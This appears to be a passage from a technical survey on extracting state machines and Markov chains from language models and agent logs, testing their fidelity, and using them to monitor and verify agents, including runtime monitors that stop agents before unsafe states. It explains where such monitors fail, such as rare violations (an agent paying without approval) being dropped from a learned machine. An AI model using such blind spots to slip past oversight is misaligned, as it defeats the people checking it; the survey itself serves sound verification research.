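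Clusters based on deeper strings might have worked better on those strings, and Friedman and colleagues agree that broader samples might help in some cases. But they point out that a direction may account for little of the variation between vectors and still be essential for unfamiliar inputs. A method that ranks directions by variation could drop it even if the sample includes such inputs.

Programs might avoid this problem, because they give a general procedure instead of summarizing the vectors in a sample. Huang and colleagues' results don't settle this, since they measured agreement only on strings of the same lengths they had used to simplify the programs.

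The 2023 experiments used small networks and simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying several at once might widen the gap. LUNA simplifies far more, reducing 131,072 numbers per token to as few as three, so its scores for false answers may not carry over to questions unlike those in TruthfulQA.

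## Building state machines from the actions of agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search function or a code editor, and reading the results. Extracting states from a network's internals requires its weights, and L* requires answers to the queries it generates. Many people who run agents have neither the weights nor these answers, but they do have logs. Recording only the type of step for each message reduces a run of many pages to a sequence such as "user, search, edit, search, execute".

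Agents' actions are easier to abstract than text because the alphabet is a few dozen action names instead of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, and the order of the actions is fairly predictable. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three collections of logs, knowing the previous action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

### From logs to a state machine

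The method first uses fixed rules to turn each message into a symbol, usually the name of the tool called, or the sender and message type if no tool was called. It then combines the sequences of symbols into a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct prefix of the runs in the logs. The run "user, search, edit, search, execute" gives six nodes, one for the empty start and one after each symbol.

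Next, the program merges all nodes whose last action is the same. The example contains "search" twice, so those two nodes become one and five states remain:

| State | Actions that can follow |
|---|---|
| Start | user |
| User | search |
| Search | edit, execute |
| Edit | search |
| Execute | none |

The merge created a loop between searching and editing, so the machine accepts runs that nobody has recorded, such as "user, search, execute" or a run with ten rounds of edits. It rejects "user, edit" because no recorded edit came directly after a user message. Every state is accepting, so the machine rejects a run only if it contains a step that the table doesn't list.

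Finally, the program drops any transition that occurred only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. If 500 runs looked like the example and one went directly from "user" to "execute", the finished machine wouldn't allow that step.

The resulting machine always has one state per action plus the start state. For twelve public datasets, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. Cho and colleagues built each machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest on it. On average, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the actions in a run. They rejected all random sequences, and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs in the datasets where the researchers tested those.

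The researchers also used the machines to predict which runs would fail. For each run, they recorded how often it visited each state, how long its messages in each state were, how many of those messages contained errors, and how improbable its transitions were. They then trained a classifier on these features. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 on the eight datasets with outcome labels and real runs. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one.

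### Learning from positive examples only

Logs contain only positive examples: they record what the agent did, not what it would never do. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every regular language from positive examples alone. Suppose a learner receives the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. If it concludes at some point that any number of a's is allowed, it may be wrong, because the true language may contain only the strings received so far. If it never concludes this, it is wrong whenever the language is unlimited. L* avoids this problem because it can query strings outside the language.

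On these logs, older algorithms that expect negative examples merged either too few states or too many. For the coding agent SWE-agent, RPNI still had 59,510 states when it reached its time limit, while EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence. Cho and colleagues' machine has 25 states.

They get around Gold's theorem by aiming for less. Their target is not the agent's full language but the list of actions that can directly follow each other, and for that it is enough to see each pair. If a transition occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is at most e^(−Np). With r transitions that each occur in at least that share, the chance of missing any of them is at most r·e^(−Np). Keeping this below δ takes

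N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

runs. For SWE-agent, r is 51. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs.

The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the proof ignores the rule that drops transitions seen only once. Requiring every transition to appear in at least two runs raises the figure to about 930. A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only transitions that occur in at least 1% of runs. By the same calculation, capturing transitions that occur in one run in 10,000 would take about 69,000 runs. In the SWE-agent logs, rare commands were still adding new states after more than 1,000 runs. This matters for safety because the actions people worry about most are often rare.

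### What the last action leaves out

A state in these machines records only the last action, so each machine is a table of which actions may follow which. When Cho and colleagues used the machines to predict the next action, the results matched those of an n-gram rule with one action of context to within 0.0009 bits.

Such a table can't express many of the properties people want to check. Suppose half the runs of a payment agent go "user, approve, look up, pay" and the other half go "user, look up, approve, pay", so every payment comes after an approval. The logs contain "look up" straight after "user" and "pay" straight after "look up", so the machine also accepts "user, look up, pay". It replays every recorded run but still gives a false alarm about unapproved payments. The two-state payment machine from the first section would avoid this false alarm because its state records the approval,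 however many steps ago it happened.

Rejecting shuffled runs is also an easy test, since a long shuffled run almost certainly contains two consecutive actions that never occur in that order in a real run. Smaller changes, such as an agent skipping a confirmation step, are harder to catch. When the researchers deleted a single action from a run, the machines rejected the result between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

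Replay also doesn't measure whether the agent chose the right action, because cancelling the wrong order produces the same symbol as cancelling the right one. The replay score alone predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, and in the customer service tests successful and failed runs produced machines with the same structure. The 0.94 therefore depends on the other features. Some of these, such as message length and error rates, can be taken from the logs without a state machine. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.793 using only the sequence of actions and 0.813 using the features for each state.

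Cho and colleagues also tried stopping SWE-agent's runs early if they became too repetitive. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

The machines may also describe the software around the model more than the model itself. One machine built from the customer service runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replayed each model's runs perfectly, but all four models had contributed runs to it. In a stricter test, machines built from one model's runs could follow an average of 96.2% to 99.0% of the actions in another's. The models clearly share most of their transitions, and some are inevitable, such as a tool call being followed by its result. The machine therefore describes the tools and the task at least as much as the model. Failure prediction was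 less accurate across models, with an average AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.877 within a model.

### Letting a language model choose the symbols

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a language model. The model reads the logs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. A symbol might stand for "read a file and found something useful", so it also records part of what the agent learned.

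The second difference is in how nodes are merged. An algorithm called Alergia starts from a similar prefix tree but merges two nodes only if what follows them looks statistically similar. In the payment example, "look up" is always followed by "approve" before an approval and by "pay" after one. Given enough runs, Alergia would keep these two states separate, and the machine would reject the unapproved payment.

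The extra memory needs more data. When Cho and colleagues ran Alergia on their own logs, it produced up to six times as many states, and in most datasets its states predicted failure less well. They attribute the worse predictions to having fewer observations per state.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested their method on a penetration-testing agent, which looks for ways to break into computers so that the owners can fix them. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines and learned a Markov chain for each machine. In one chain, the agent used a decisive weakness immediately after finding it only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Another chain had 57 states, which the researchers cut to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success. Each run had at most 20 steps, so the 57-state chain was learned from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state, and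 its probabilities are rough.

They judged the chains by how much they helped a much smaller model. That model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own, and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one step at a time. The suggestions drew on commands recorded from the stronger agent, so the chains evidently contain useful information about the task. The experiment didn't test whether the chains predict what the stronger agent would do in new runs.

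### Predicting violations before they happen

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of states to human experts. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The states are then combinations of three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. Counting how often one state follows another in recorded runs gives a Markov chain, as in LUNA. In the household example, about 17% of the steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on.

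From the chain, a program computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from where it is now. If this falls below a threshold, the program stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table gives the results for household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
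| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

A program that stopped every run at the start would reach 0%, so the 2.6% isn't impressive by itself. The warnings are better evidence that the chain identifies risky situations, because they prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and the agent still completed most of the tasks it had completed before.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the method gave its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision.

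The method comes with a statistical guarantee, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. For the household tasks, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per chain, but Wang and colleagues used 30. The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. If the experts leave out a relevant fact, more runs won't correct the mistake. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) therefore proposes checking how well such a chain fits the recorded runs before using it to estimate an agent's reliability.

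Cho and colleagues compared their failure predictor with their own version of ProbGuard on five datasets, and the predictor scored higher on all of them. They had no expert-written facts for these datasets, so their version of ProbGuard used action names as states instead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well ProbGuard works as designed.

### Compact states that the agent itself uses

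One can also build the state into the agent. An agent normally rereads its history at every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced that history with a short record that an ordinary Python program updates after each action. When the task is to find an object and put it somewhere, the record contains the agent's location, what it is holding, where it has already looked and which phase of the task it is in. A language model wrote and revised the programs, and a search procedure kept those that were short and still let the agent succeed.

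Without the history, the agent's next action can depend on the past only through this record. A Markov chain fitted to logs has to assume the same kind of dependence. The record can take far too many values to draw them all in a diagram, but people can read the program.

This test measures the agent's success, not whether it acts as it did before. Chittepu and colleagues proved that if the two versions of the agent choose actions with nearly the same probabilities throughout a task, their success rates must also be close. But two versions can have similar success rates while acting differently, for example by searching the cupboards for a cup in a different order. A record that passes this test therefore preserves the agent's success rate but may be useless for predicting its next action.

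On 254 new tasks, each run three times, agents with the compact record succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for agents with the full history. The difference is within the margin of error. The record cut the model's input by up to 71%. But in two of the ten task families, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. A compact state may still exist for those families, because the search tried only a limited number of programs.

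The researchers then hid parts of the record from the agent to find out which parts it needed. Hiding progress information lowered success by 36 percentage points. In the cleaning tasks, success fell from 73% to 4% when they hid the note of which objects were already clean, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

A record sufficient for one model may leave out something another model needs. Chittepu and colleagues developed the programs with GPT-5.6 Luna, then used them unchanged with Qwen-3.5-397B on the household tasks. Qwen's success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full history (95% confidence interval from 5.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher).

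## Checking whether the abstraction is faithful

All the methods described so far can return a wrong automaton, tree or program, so the result needs a separate test. The simplest test is to estimate its fidelity from random inputs.

### Sampled agreement

If the model and the abstraction disagree on a share ε of inputs, the chance that m independent samples contain no disagreement is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Pushing this chance below δ takes

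m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

samples, or 6,908 if ε and δ are both 0.001. A tester who draws that many and finds no disagreement can be 99.9% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. A few disagreements loosen the bound. With three in 10,000 samples, the observed rate is 0.03%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.08%.

A test with 6,908 samples has about a 99.3% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs. Catching it with 99.9% probability takes 6.9 million samples. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the behaviour would occur about once a day.

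The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from, and people looking for a weakness won't draw their inputs from it. If testers suspect certain inputs are risky, they can sample those separately. Suppose one refund request in a thousand mentions a lawyer. A general sample of 6,908 requests contains about seven of these, too few for a useful guarantee about them. A second sample of 6,908 requests that all mention a lawyer gives the same guarantee for that group as the first gives for requests in general.

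The samples must also be independent of each other and of the abstraction. Taking 6,908 tokens from 50 conversations doesn't give 6,908 independent samples, because one unusual conversation can affect hundreds of them. Testing on the data used to build the abstraction is worse, because someone who tries enough candidates will find one that fits by luck. To account for this, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) adds a term to its sample sizes that grows with the number of candidates. By the same reasoning, because about 10^114 DFAs have nine states and 13 symbols, a DFA chosen because it fits the sample needs about 270,000 samples for the guarantee that 6,908 fresh ones would give.

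Adriaensen and Maene criticise a common score, sequence accuracy, which counts a string as correct if the network allows each of its symbols and then allows it to end. If all the test strings belong to the language, a network that allows everything scores 100%. Replaying recorded runs on a state machine has the same weakness, so the test should include inputs that the abstraction rejects.

### Do prefixes in the same state behave alike?

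An abstraction can predict single steps almost perfectly even if its states are wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards, even though it contains no information about the board.

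The problem is that different states can allow the same moves for a long time. For one pair of Connect Four positions, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves that are legal from both. They therefore propose two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which compare longer continuations:

- The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
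- The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that should tell them apart after one prefix and rejects them after the other.

Vafa and colleagues compare a network with an automaton known to be true, such as the rules of a game. To judge an abstraction, one can substitute it for the true automaton. For example, the compression test would show that the payment machine built from logs is unfaithful, because it doesn't distinguish a "look up" before approval from one after it.

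The compression test is the more informative one for automata learned by L*, because L* already has a suffix that separates each pair of states, but its only evidence for merging two prefixes is that they agree on the suffixes in its table.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The true automaton consists of the destination and the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

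By the usual measures, all three models had learned the map. Their top predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

The researchers then replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to create detours. In the table, a perfect model would score 1 on both compression and distinction (the share of true differences that the model reproduced). The last four columns show the share of routes that were valid at each detour rate.

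| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The training data for the two shortest-route models contained few ways of reaching each intersection, and these models often failed to recover from a single wrong turn. The random-walk model handled detours well even though it failed the compression test half the time. That test counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. This makes it very strict, because two prefixes fail if the model gives some turn a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. In this experiment, the distinction score better predicted which models would handle detours.

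Even so, the random-walk model hadn't learned a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a map from its routes and got streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. To check whether occasional errors explained this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

Results for the board game Othello were similar. A transformer trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on random legal games did well throughout. The two had scored about equally on older measures.

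Vafa and colleagues also gave chat models from 2023 and 2024 puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. The most consistent of the eight models did so in 53%.

Detours can also test an abstraction. A tester replaces some of the model's tokens with others that the abstraction allows, then checks whether the abstraction still matches what the model generates next. This tests prefixes that are rare in ordinary use, but the tester must be able to have the model continue from a partial answer, which some vendors no longer allow.

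### Which states does the model use when it learns something new?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models use the true state when they learn a new task. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other inputs. They repeated this many times with different labels. If a model relies on the state, its predictions across these rounds should match for inputs in the same state and be unrelated for inputs in different states.

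One task was following a walker along a line of five positions. The transformer always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling states apart, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game made the model worse at telling boards apart.

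This is probably because the models group boards by their legal moves, which is all they need to predict the next legal move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They repeated the search on five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that was given the masses and positions directly.

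Further training changes the model, so these results don't refute an automaton as a description of what the model did before. But the scores have some predictive value, since models that scored better on Othello also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as deciding which colour has more pieces.

### Kolen's objection

An abstraction may pass some of these tests and still reflect the choices of the person who built it. Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, raised this objection against researchers who divided the vectors of recurrent networks into regions and called the regions states.

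Small differences between hidden vectors can grow until they change a network's output. Kolen built a network with three hidden numbers that outputs A or B at each step, and started it from 1,000 hidden vectors within 0.01 of each other. All of them gave A at first. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps the vectors had spread across the whole region the network can reach. In a network like this, any region, however small, contains vectors that will eventually give different outputs and so can't be grouped into one automaton state.

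The other part concerns the observer. Suppose an observer looks at a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length, such as rrrlll or rrrllll. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can be arbitrarily long, so no finite automaton describes the resulting language, though the kind of grammar that describes nested brackets could. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language too complex even for that kind of grammar.

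Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, describe a single system with a slowly changing speed that behaves like the whole collection of wheels. The complexity therefore doesn't require pooling many wheels, although a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run. They also point out that the number of states depends on how closely one looks. A rock has one state for most purposes and a vast number at the level of atoms.

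The objection is strongest against methods such as LUNA that cluster hidden vectors. It also applies to the choice of symbols for an agent's actions. It is weaker against L*, which uses regions of vectors only to search for counterexamples. Kolen accepts that the objection doesn't matter to someone who uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network.

### Finer partitions, noise and interventions

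If the automaton's states are real, a finer partition of the network's hidden-state space should produce the same ones. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tried this on small networks whose hidden state consists of two numbers. They extracted one automaton using a 200 × 200 grid over that space and another using a 500 × 500 grid. The extraction program starts with two groups of points, accepting and rejecting, and keeps splitting any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol.

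For some networks the number of states settled. One had two states on both grids, and another went from 21 on the coarse grid to seven on the fine one. For others the number kept growing, for example from 341 to 881, which suggests that no finite automaton describes them exactly. One network moved from the second group to the first between two consecutive rounds of training. Before the change, the program had reached 2,564 states on the fine grid. Afterwards it stopped at four, although the weights had moved by only 0.004 and both versions classified every training string correctly.

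The network with seven states had no visible clusters, so a plot of the vectors isn't a reliable guide. Blair and Pollack call their results strong evidence rather than proof and don't expect the method to be efficient in higher dimensions. A grid with 500 divisions for each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 vector would have about 10^2073 cells. With a language model, one can only vary the number of clusters or directions and check whether the same states and predictions reappear.

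Another reply to Kolen is that a network can't rely on differences that noise blurs. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. Casey (1996) reached a similar conclusion for recurrent networks in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, and later addressed an error in the proof in *Correction to Proof*. According to Blair and Pollack, Casey also showed that a fine enough grid will recover the automaton from any network that reliably behaves like one. The automaton may still be far too large to use.

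A third way to check faithfulness is to intervene in the network. Suppose a tester thinks one direction in a model's vectors encodes whether a payment has approval. The tester can run a conversation without approval, change only that direction to its value from an approved conversation, and see whether the model now makes the payment. Replacing all the vectors wouldn't test the role of that direction, because the model would then continue the approved conversation.

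Such a test can show which set of states the model uses. Vafa and colleagues noted in 2025 that a classifier trained on the vectors can't show this, because many different sets of states may be predictable from the same vectors. Interventions can also mislead, since the altered vectors may be ones the network would never produce itself.

### How long must the test strings be?

Two machines can agree on every short string and differ on longer ones. Suppose one accepts a string if it has at least six alternating blocks of a's and b's, and the other requires at least seven. Both reject every string of up to five symbols, and they first disagree at six symbols, on strings such as ababab.

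For two DFAs with m and n states, testing every string shorter than m + n symbols is enough to prove that they agree on all strings. A network has no known number of states, so the tester needs some other bound.

In October 2026, Henry and colleagues gave such a bound for pairs of fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. If two such transformers agree on every string up to a length C, they agree on all strings. The proof uses an automaton that tracks both transformers and moves to a special state when they disagree. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so every symbol on the shortest route to a disagreement must lead to a new state. That route therefore can't be longer than the longest chain of states.

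Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use whichever is smaller. One contains the number of values the number format can represent, raised to a power slightly larger than the number of dimensions per attention head. For 16-bit numbers and 64 dimensions, this factor alone is about 10^313. The other can be much smaller for small alphabets, but the researchers say the constants are still too large to give realistic lengths for particular models. They also proved that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and the number of representable values. The bound gets larger if some heads attend only to a window of recent tokens. The theorem doesn't cover position encodings, which most current models use.

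A second result uses the error rate on short random strings to bound the error rate on longer ones. By the end of a long random string, the automaton has almost certainly reached a state it will never leave, so making the string longer changes little. If the alphabet has two symbols, C = 10, and the error rate is at most 0.1% on random strings of up to 62 symbols, then the error rate stays below 0.3% at every greater length.

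A few long test strings can also be more useful than many short ones. In the worst case with two symbols and a chain of ten steps, only one in 1,024 random strings of ten symbols goes through the whole chain, while more than half of those with 20 symbols do. In training experiments by Henry and colleagues, longer strings likewise greatly reduced the number of examples a transformer needed.

No such bound exists for transformers that can count exactly, even those with only two layers, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. If a program could compute a safe length from the size of two transformers, it could decide whether they are equivalent by testing every string up to that length. It could then decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string by comparing it with a transformer that rejects every string. But these transformers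 can encode equations. A simple one accepts only strings in which the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's, and a more complicated one can check a multiplication. The program could therefore decide whether any system of such equations has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues found that the string length that tests must cover can grow exponentially with the size of the program that describes the transformer, but no faster. In practice, testers can try every string up to the length their compute allows. Beyond that they have to sample, and the samples should include strings as long as any the deployed system will read.

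### Can a program prove that the two are equivalent?

Comparing two DFAs takes polynomial time, but *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that comparing nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete, and so probably intractable in general. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete for two hard-attention transformers, and it can be impossible to solve for an automaton and a recurrent network.

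Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units and unlimited precision is equivalent to an automaton. Their automaton has a single state and, at each step, writes another "a" or stops, each with probability 1/2. Their network simulates a Turing machine in its hidden activations and gives the same probabilities as the automaton as long as the machine keeps running. If the machine halts, one unit switches on and the probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between such a network and an automaton either, because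 a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

The problem becomes decidable if each model's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1 and the question is only whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than c. A program can list strings until they account for all but c of the probability under each model. No remaining string's probability can then differ by more than c. This test is of little use for ordinary text, because almost every long text has a tiny probability under any model, so two models that produce completely different text can pass.

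Limiting the length of the strings doesn't make the comparison easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that checking exact equality up to a given length is EXP-hard for their unlimited-precision networks, so the time needed can grow exponentially. Deciding whether any probability differs by more than c is NP-hard even at finite precision. In that proof, however, the network ignores its input, and all the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can be in several states at once. So the result doesn't show that comparing a network with a small deterministic machine is equally hard.

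### What a fidelity report should state

- The exact behaviour it covers, including the model version, prompt, decoding settings and the output compared.
- How the testers drew the inputs, and whether they did so after the abstraction was final.
- The number of independent samples, the number of disagreements and the resulting upper limit on the error rate, for example "none in 6,908, so below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence".
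- Separate results for each state or leaf, for different lengths and for any inputs thought to be risky.
- The score of a trivial abstraction, such as one that accepts everything or always gives the most common answer.
- How often the model agrees with itself when it receives the same input again.
- The results of the compression and distinction tests, with the probability above which a token counts as allowed.
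- The agreement after forced detours, or the reason why the testers couldn't run any.
- The longest strings used for building the abstraction, for testing it and in deployment.
- For states found by clustering, how the states and predictions change with a finer partition, and the result of any intervention.
- Every known counterexample, and which claims rest on a proof or a complete check rather than on samples.

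## Using an abstraction in testing and verification

An abstraction with known errors can still help a tester find inputs on which the model misbehaves, because the tester can check each input it suggests by running the model itself. It can also reduce the number of tests needed to estimate an error rate. But it usually can't show that a behaviour never occurs or that a set of tests is complete.

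### Conformance testing

Besides helping L* find counterexamples, conformance testing can check whether a program matches an automaton that specifies what it should do. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed separately in the 1970s, can prove with a finite set of tests that the two match on all inputs, if the tester knows an upper bound on the program's number of states.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state DFA that accepts a string of a's and b's if the second-to-last symbol is an a. The tester needs, for each state, a prefix that leads to it (the empty string, a, aa and ab), and suffixes that tell the states apart (the empty string and a). The answers for the two suffixes, in that order, are reject and reject after the empty prefix, reject and accept after a, accept and accept after aa,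 and accept and reject after ab.

If the program gives the same four pairs of answers, it has at least four states. If it also has at most four, the tester has found them all and only needs to check where each transition leads, by inserting one symbol between prefix and suffix. The whole test takes 14 different strings. Testing every string shorter than eight symbols takes 255, and would also prove that two four-state DFAs accept the same strings.

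If a program has more states than its specification, the extra states may be detectable only with longer input sequences. With e extra states, the tester has to insert every sequence of up to e + 1 symbols. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) gives the resulting number of tests as proportional to n² × k^(e+1), where n is the number of states in the specification and k is the size of the alphabet.

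They add that the exponential factor is unavoidable. To see why, suppose the specification has one state and always outputs "OK". A program with one extra state could output "OK" except when one particular symbol comes straight after another particular symbol. There is such a program for every pair of symbols, so the tests must include every pair. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000², or 2.5 billion pairs. The table shows the factor k^(e+1) for alphabets of different sizes:

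| Alphabet | No extra states | 1 extra | 3 extra | 5 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 13 symbols (numbers) | 13 | 169 | 28,561 | 4.8 million |
| 25 symbols (an agent's actions) | 25 | 625 | 390,625 | 244 million |
| 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^28 |

At 1,000 tests per second, 2.5 billion tests take about a month. Allowing for a second extra state would increase that to about 4,000 years. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that the number of extra states is hard to bound even for ordinary software. A language model may have vastly more states than any automaton learned from it.

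A claim of test coverage therefore needs to state which possible faults the tests would catch. Kocsis and colleagues call this set of faults the fault domain. One example is all automata with at most one more state than the specification. Tests that visit every state and transition of an abstraction may still miss states that the model has and the abstraction lacks.

A smaller alphabet keeps the number of tests manageable. But if the symbols are classes of messages, each test uses only one message from each class, and testers have to assume that the model treats the others the same way, which may be false. The W-method also assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Kocsis and colleagues extend it to nondeterministic automata and to automata with whole-number weights, but neither extension covers next-token probabilities.

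Testers who know the software around the model can skip any sequence of inputs that the software cannot produce. Larrauri and Bloem use this to test one component of a larger system, and their method could handle systems with up to a thousand states.

### When a proof about the abstraction holds for the model

Verification tools often prove that a program never does something by proving it for a simpler abstraction. As with the two-state payment machine, this works if the abstraction allows everything the program can do. *Abstraction and Refinement in Static Model-Checking* (2009) calls such an abstraction an over-approximation. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) expresses the condition as a relation between states called a simulation. Whenever the program can take a step, the abstraction can take a matching one, so if the program can reach a forbidden state,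 the abstraction can reach a counterpart of that state.

An over-approximation can raise false alarms, which *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) calls spurious counterexamples. Verification tools typically refine the abstraction to exclude them and repeat the check. An under-approximation allows only things the program can do, but may leave some of them out.

| Type of abstraction | If it contains no violation | If it contains a violation |
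|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The model has none either | Possibly a false alarm, so run it on the model |
| Under-approximation | The model may still have one | The violation is real |
| Neither | The model may still have one | Possibly a false alarm, so run it on the model |

Most learned abstractions are neither, because learning methods try to match the model and make mistakes in both directions. Suppose an agent gets approval before paying in 9,999 of 10,000 logged runs and pays straight away in the other. Cho and colleagues' method drops transitions that occurred only once, so it would leave out the direct step from the user's message to the payment. A verification tool would then correctly prove that the resulting machine never pays without approval, although the logs show that the agent did. High fidelity doesn't solve this, because the few runs where the machine and the agent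 disagree may be the violations.

The condition does hold if software forces the model to follow the automaton. When a program blocks every token that would break a number format, the DFA for that format over-approximates the outputs, even if it predicts poorly which number the model will write. Automata derived from the model's design, such as those for masked hard-attention transformers, also meet the condition if the proof covers the model in use.

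Over-approximation isn't very useful for a model that samples without top-k or top-p, because such a model can generate any string. It could therefore break any content rule that forbids at least one string, so verification has to consider how likely a violation is.

An abstraction can be used to estimate how often a language model breaks a rule if the two have similar distributions over complete outputs. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.01 between them, and the abstraction breaks the rule with probability 0.002, then the model's probability of breaking it could be anywhere from zero to 0.012, which is six times the abstraction's. The estimate is only informative about violations that are more common than the abstraction's error.

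### Choosing tests with a crude surrogate

Suppose a company wants to know how often its model misjudges refund requests. It has 1,000 requests, but an expert has to check each answer, and the company can only afford 100 checks. A surrogate, such as a decision tree or a small language model, picks out 100 requests that the model is likely to misjudge. The model gets 30 of these wrong, plus nine of the other 900, so the true error rate is 3.9%.

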